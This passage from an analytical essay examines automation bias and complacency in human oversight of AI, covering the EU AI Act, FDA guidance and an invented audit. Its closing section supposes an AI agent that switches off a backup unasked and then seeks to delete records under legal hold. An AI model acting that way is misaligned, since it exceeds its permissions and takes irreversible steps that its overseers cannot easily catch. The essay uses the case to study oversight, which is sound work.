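The definition also sets no standard for when reliance is wrong. "Relying or over-relying" would literally include Ann, who was right not to check her order forms. The word "automatically" suggests that the drafters meant unthinking reliance, but that can be right too.

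There is still time to settle these questions, because an amending regulation has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, though it left Article 14 unchanged. According to the regulation's text on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

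In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines will deal with compliance. The law firm Arthur Cox says that, under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk.

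### Who has to do something about it

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that Article 14 appears to be the first EU provision to name one. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included the reference, and they found little in the legislative history to explain it.

Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the duty to raise awareness of automation bias falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. Article 14 puts this duty on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, decides how many files each reviewer gets and how much training they receive. Another article requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers and support them, but doesn't mention automation bias.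 Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the awareness duty as far as they control the causes of the bias.

They also worry that providers will try to meet the duty just by putting a notice in the manual. They think this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This reading is sensible, but it goes somewhat beyond a clause that only asks for people to be able to "remain aware". It also makes enforcement harder, since a regulator would have to show that the bias had occurred.

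A single decision will rarely show this. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look at the conditions reviewers worked under or check time stamps for signs of inattention. It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example they borrow, a provider promises that its hiring software will select candidates from every group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software then selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software has failed the provider's test, but an overseer could still reasonably judge the selection fair because the numbers are so small. If she accepts it, an investigator can't simply count her decision as an error.

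Providers might also overcorrect. A provider that is liable only when reviewers trust its system too much has a reason to make them trust it too little, for example by warning that every output may be wrong. Reviewers would then reject some correct recommendations, which would harm the deployer and the people being assessed. Article 14 does not cover Moray's "sceptical" operator.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research, preferably on human-AI interaction in general. A standard that referred only to research on "automation bias" could leave out the monitoring experiments, as Romeo and Conti's search terms did.

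Laux and Ruschemeier note that a decision could still count as automated in law when the provider and the deployer have done everything the AI Act requires, including under Article 14. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. This test doesn't depend on why the person went along with the score, so it works equally well whichever term is used.

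### One term in policy

Policy documents outside the EU also tend to use one term for both complacency and automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automation bias as "the tendency for an individual to over-rely on an automated system". It uses the term to cover reduced vigilance and errors of both omission and commission. "In severe instances", people follow a recommendation despite contradictory evidence.

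This treats discounting evidence as a worse case of not looking at it, which seems wrong. A reviewer who reads the evidence and gives it too little weight has done more of her job than one who never opened the file, though the consequences may be the same.

Their examples also show how broadly they use the term "automation bias". Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he got so comfortable that he "ended up blowing by exits" while busy with emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver using Autopilot died when it failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Both men stopped monitoring, which is complacency in the 1993 sense. "Automation bias" is an awkward name for the second case especially, because the driver did not follow the system's instructions.

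In the British Post Office scandal, by contrast, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Kahn and colleagues write that people accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence against it. Telling those people to monitor the software more often would not have addressed the problem, since they already had reason to doubt it and preferred to believe that hundreds of thefts had occurred.

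The broad term suits the paper's purpose of sorting causes by whether users, designers or organisations can act on them. Its recommendations are standards for what users must understand, consistent interface design, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. An organisation can adopt all of these without knowing whether its problem is complacency or automation bias, but it would have more trouble deciding what to teach in training.

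The US Food and Drug Administration's definition of automation bias has legal consequences. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes automation bias as people's tendency to over-rely on "a suggestion from an automated system". It also includes failing to act because no prompt came, which fits poorly with the word "suggestion". The only source it cites for the term is Cummings's 2004 paper, whose definition has the same problem with missing prompts.

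The FDA considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate as a medical device. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time for this in urgent cases, and that automation bias increases as a result. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption.

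Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this point controversial and objects that the FDA relies on one article from before smartphones were widespread. The article's age is a weak objection by itself. A stronger one is that Lyell's students made errors without time pressure, and Rosbach's pathologists were no more likely to defer wrongly under it. But the FDA's rule doesn't really depend on the claim about bias, because a doctor who has no time to check a recommendation can't catch its errors, whatever her attitude to computers.

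### An invented audit

Suppose a benefits office wants to know how well its reviewers oversee an AI that screens claims (the figures here are invented). The office plants 40 known errors among the reviewers' ordinary files. In 20, the AI failed to flag a problem, and in the other 20 it made a wrong recommendation. The reviewers miss 14 of the unflagged problems and accept 12 of the wrong recommendations. That is 26 out of 40, or 65%, and a manager who reads only that figure might order a training course on automation bias.

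Each file contains one document that would have exposed the error. The office's logs show what the reviewers did with it in the 26 files they got wrong:

| What happened to the deciding document | AI raised no flag | AI recommended wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Opened, with no effect on the decision | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Contradiction noted, then overridden | 1 | 1 | 2 |
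| All errors | 14 | 12 | 26 |

If the manager sorts the errors by type, she counts 14 cases of complacency and 12 of automation bias, apparently two problems of similar size. Sorting them by what the reviewers did with the evidence instead gives 21 cases of not looking at it, two of discounting it, and three that she can't classify. In those three, the reviewer may have looked at the evidence without noticing the contradiction, or may have noticed it and dismissed it without writing anything down. Discounting therefore accounts for two to five errors.

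The table also allows a rough estimate of how many more errors the reviewers could have caught by always opening the deciding document. If they opened it in all 14 files they got right, they opened it 19 times in total and caught the error 74% of the time. At the same rate, they would have caught about 15 more errors by opening it in the other 21 files, and missed about 11 instead of 26. This estimate may be optimistic, because people probably open the document when a file already looks odd.

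To find out how many of these errors the AI caused, the office needs a randomly chosen comparison group to review the same files without it. Suppose this group misses 10 of the 20 problems that the AI didn't flag, because they are hard to see, and makes the wrong decision in only 3 of the 20 files where the AI gave bad advice. Reviewers using the AI missed 14 problems and made 12 wrong decisions, so the AI accounts for 4 of the missed problems and 9 of the wrong decisions. Most of the errors it caused therefore came from its bad advice, even though missed problems were slightly more common.

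Skipping even some of the 21 unopened documents may have been reasonable, because real errors are much rarer than planted ones. Suppose the AI normally gets one file in 200 wrong and opening the document takes five minutes. If an uncaught error in a small claim takes 400 minutes to put right, counting the claimant's time as well as the office's, skipping the document saves five minutes and loses at most two on average, so it is reasonable. If an error in a large claim takes 4,000 minutes to put right, skipping the document loses up to 20 minutes on average. Even if opening it catches only 74% of errors, that saves about 15 minutes, so the reviewer should open it. If 15 of the 21 unopened documents belonged to small claims, only the other six omissions fell below the normative rate of checking.

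The office should also score some files that the AI got right, because a team that overruled the AI every time would be useless but would still get a perfect score on the 40 planted errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight scheme in this way could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that European legislators or standards bodies would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. An office that already keeps logs could run a small version fairly cheaply. The comparison group is the expensive part, but it is needed to show whether the AI made the reviewers worse.

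### Remedies for each route

Most errors in the audit came from people not checking, so the first remedies to consider are those that get them to check. The life-support experiments are good evidence for letting people see the system fail during training, although this helped only against the kind of failure they had seen.

The benefits office would therefore have to show its reviewers both problems the AI failed to flag and wrong recommendations, and would probably have to do so again whenever an update changed how the AI fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to carry their trust over to other systems, which might be less capable. They also note that drivers often learn about new features from written notes sent with a software update, without being tested on whether they understood.

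Reducing workload is an obvious remedy if competing tasks are the cause, but Lyell's students made errors even without competing tasks. Making each check easier may be more useful for a reviewer with hundreds of claims, for instance by showing the deciding document next to the recommendation. But the reviewer might then look at documents they would otherwise have skipped and still miss some of the errors.

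Tesla has tried alerts that demand attention in two million cars. It recalled the cars in December 2023, after US safety regulators investigated hundreds of Autopilot crashes, and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and extra checks on whether the driver was paying attention. The update could eventually suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks. Four months later, the regulators opened a new investigation into the feature and the update. When Kahn and colleagues wrote, it was not clear whether the changes had worked.

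Accountability helped Skitka's students but not professional pilots. It could also backfire, as suggested by the Canadian judges and lawyers who used software they doubted in order to protect themselves. An office that disciplines reviewers for bad outcomes only when they overruled the AI gives them the same reason to defer to it. Holding reviewers accountable for what they checked would avoid this, and the logs make it possible.

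Article 14 contains one stricter safeguard. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Skitka's students did no better in pairs, but they worked together, so that result may not apply to separate checks. Even two people who check separately might each feel less responsible if they know the other will check too.

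Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's at least ensures that they have one. It is also one of the few remedies here that researchers have used with advice from AI, though only to measure how much the advice influenced people. The results are discouraging for its use against discounting, because some of Rosbach's pathologists and Klingbeil's players still abandoned their own judgment for the AI's. Neither experiment compared these people with others who saw the advice first, so the procedure may still have helped. But recording a judgment first takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

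Reviewers could use the AI's displayed confidence to decide which files to check. In the invented office, suppose the AI marks 200 of every 2,000 files as uncertain, and these contain six of its ten errors. A small claim marked uncertain now carries an average loss of 12 minutes (6/200 × 400), which makes a five-minute check worthwhile. For the other 1,800 files, the average loss is under one minute. A reviewer who checks only the uncertain files will have the right policy, but the four remaining errors will be very hard to catch because she has good reason not to check the files that contain them. If the AI is no more likely to be wrong when it reports uncertainty, the display will direct her to the wrong files.

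Wickens and colleagues recommended this kind of display, but it offers little protection against silent failures, because an AI that has not detected a problem has no uncertainty about it to display.

The main remedy in the FDA's guidance is explanation. The guidance recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it used and how well it did in clinical studies, and that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. This could help clinicians who want to check the software's output, but those who don't will just have more to leave unread, and the FDA itself warns against overloading users.

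A language model's explanation could also lead a reviewer to dismiss a justified doubt, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. An explanation such as "page 4 gives her income as £900" is safer than a fluent paragraph on why the claim is probably sound, because the reviewer can check page 4 in a few seconds.

### Approving what an agent does

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, sending messages or running programs, and often ask a person to approve some of them. That person is taking advice when the agent asks for permission and supervising when it acts without asking. The person's role therefore no longer separates complacency from automation bias, because the same person has both roles and may switch between them every minute.

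Suppose, in another invented case, that an agent is clearing out a company's old customer records. It turns off a nightly backup without asking, and its supervisor doesn't notice the entry in the activity log. It then asks to delete a folder of records that the company must keep for a lawsuit, and she approves. Missing the log entry is an error of omission, and approving the deletion is an error of commission. But she may have made both errors because she had stopped reading what the agent was doing. Or she may have seen the words "legal hold" in the folder's name and assumed that the agent had taken them into account. The difference between not looking and discounting still applies here, and it determines the remedy. A screen that lists the folder's contents before she can approve would help if she had stopped reading, but probably not if she had seen the words and discounted them.

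Agents do make the evidence harder to define. Deleting a folder may be harmless if a backup exists but disastrous if the agent turned the backup off an hour earlier. A supervisor could read the whole deletion request and still not know the backup was off, because that was in the log of an action she was never asked about. Her failure to monitor that log would then lead her to accept bad advice. A record of which requests she opened would wrongly suggest that she had checked properly.

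A very high approval rate is consistent with both good oversight of a good agent and no oversight at all. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and one is harmful, a perfect supervisor approves 999 and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 1,000. The time a supervisor takes over each request is better evidence, but an experienced supervisor can recognise a routine command at a glance. Planting harmful requests, as in the audit, would distinguish supervisors who check from those who don't much faster than waiting for real ones.

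Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) considers automation bias a bigger concern as AI agents become more capable. Its guidance on agents recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing whether the oversight still works. This is a recommendation, not a finding about how people behave, but a simple calculation supports it. If a supervisor gets 200 requests a day and needs 30 seconds to read each one properly, reading them all takes 100 minutes. If she has to approve only the 20 that concern irreversible actions, it takes ten minutes, and she is much more likely to read them.

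The drawback is that the agent now takes the other 180 actions without asking. Turning off the backup might well have been one of them, since a backup can be turned back on. Fewer requests should mean fewer careless approvals, but the supervisor also has to notice more without a prompt. A company that took "automation bias" to mean accepting bad requests would count this as an improvement and might never measure what she misses between checkpoints. Its audits should therefore include harmful actions that the agent takes without asking, as well as harmful requests.
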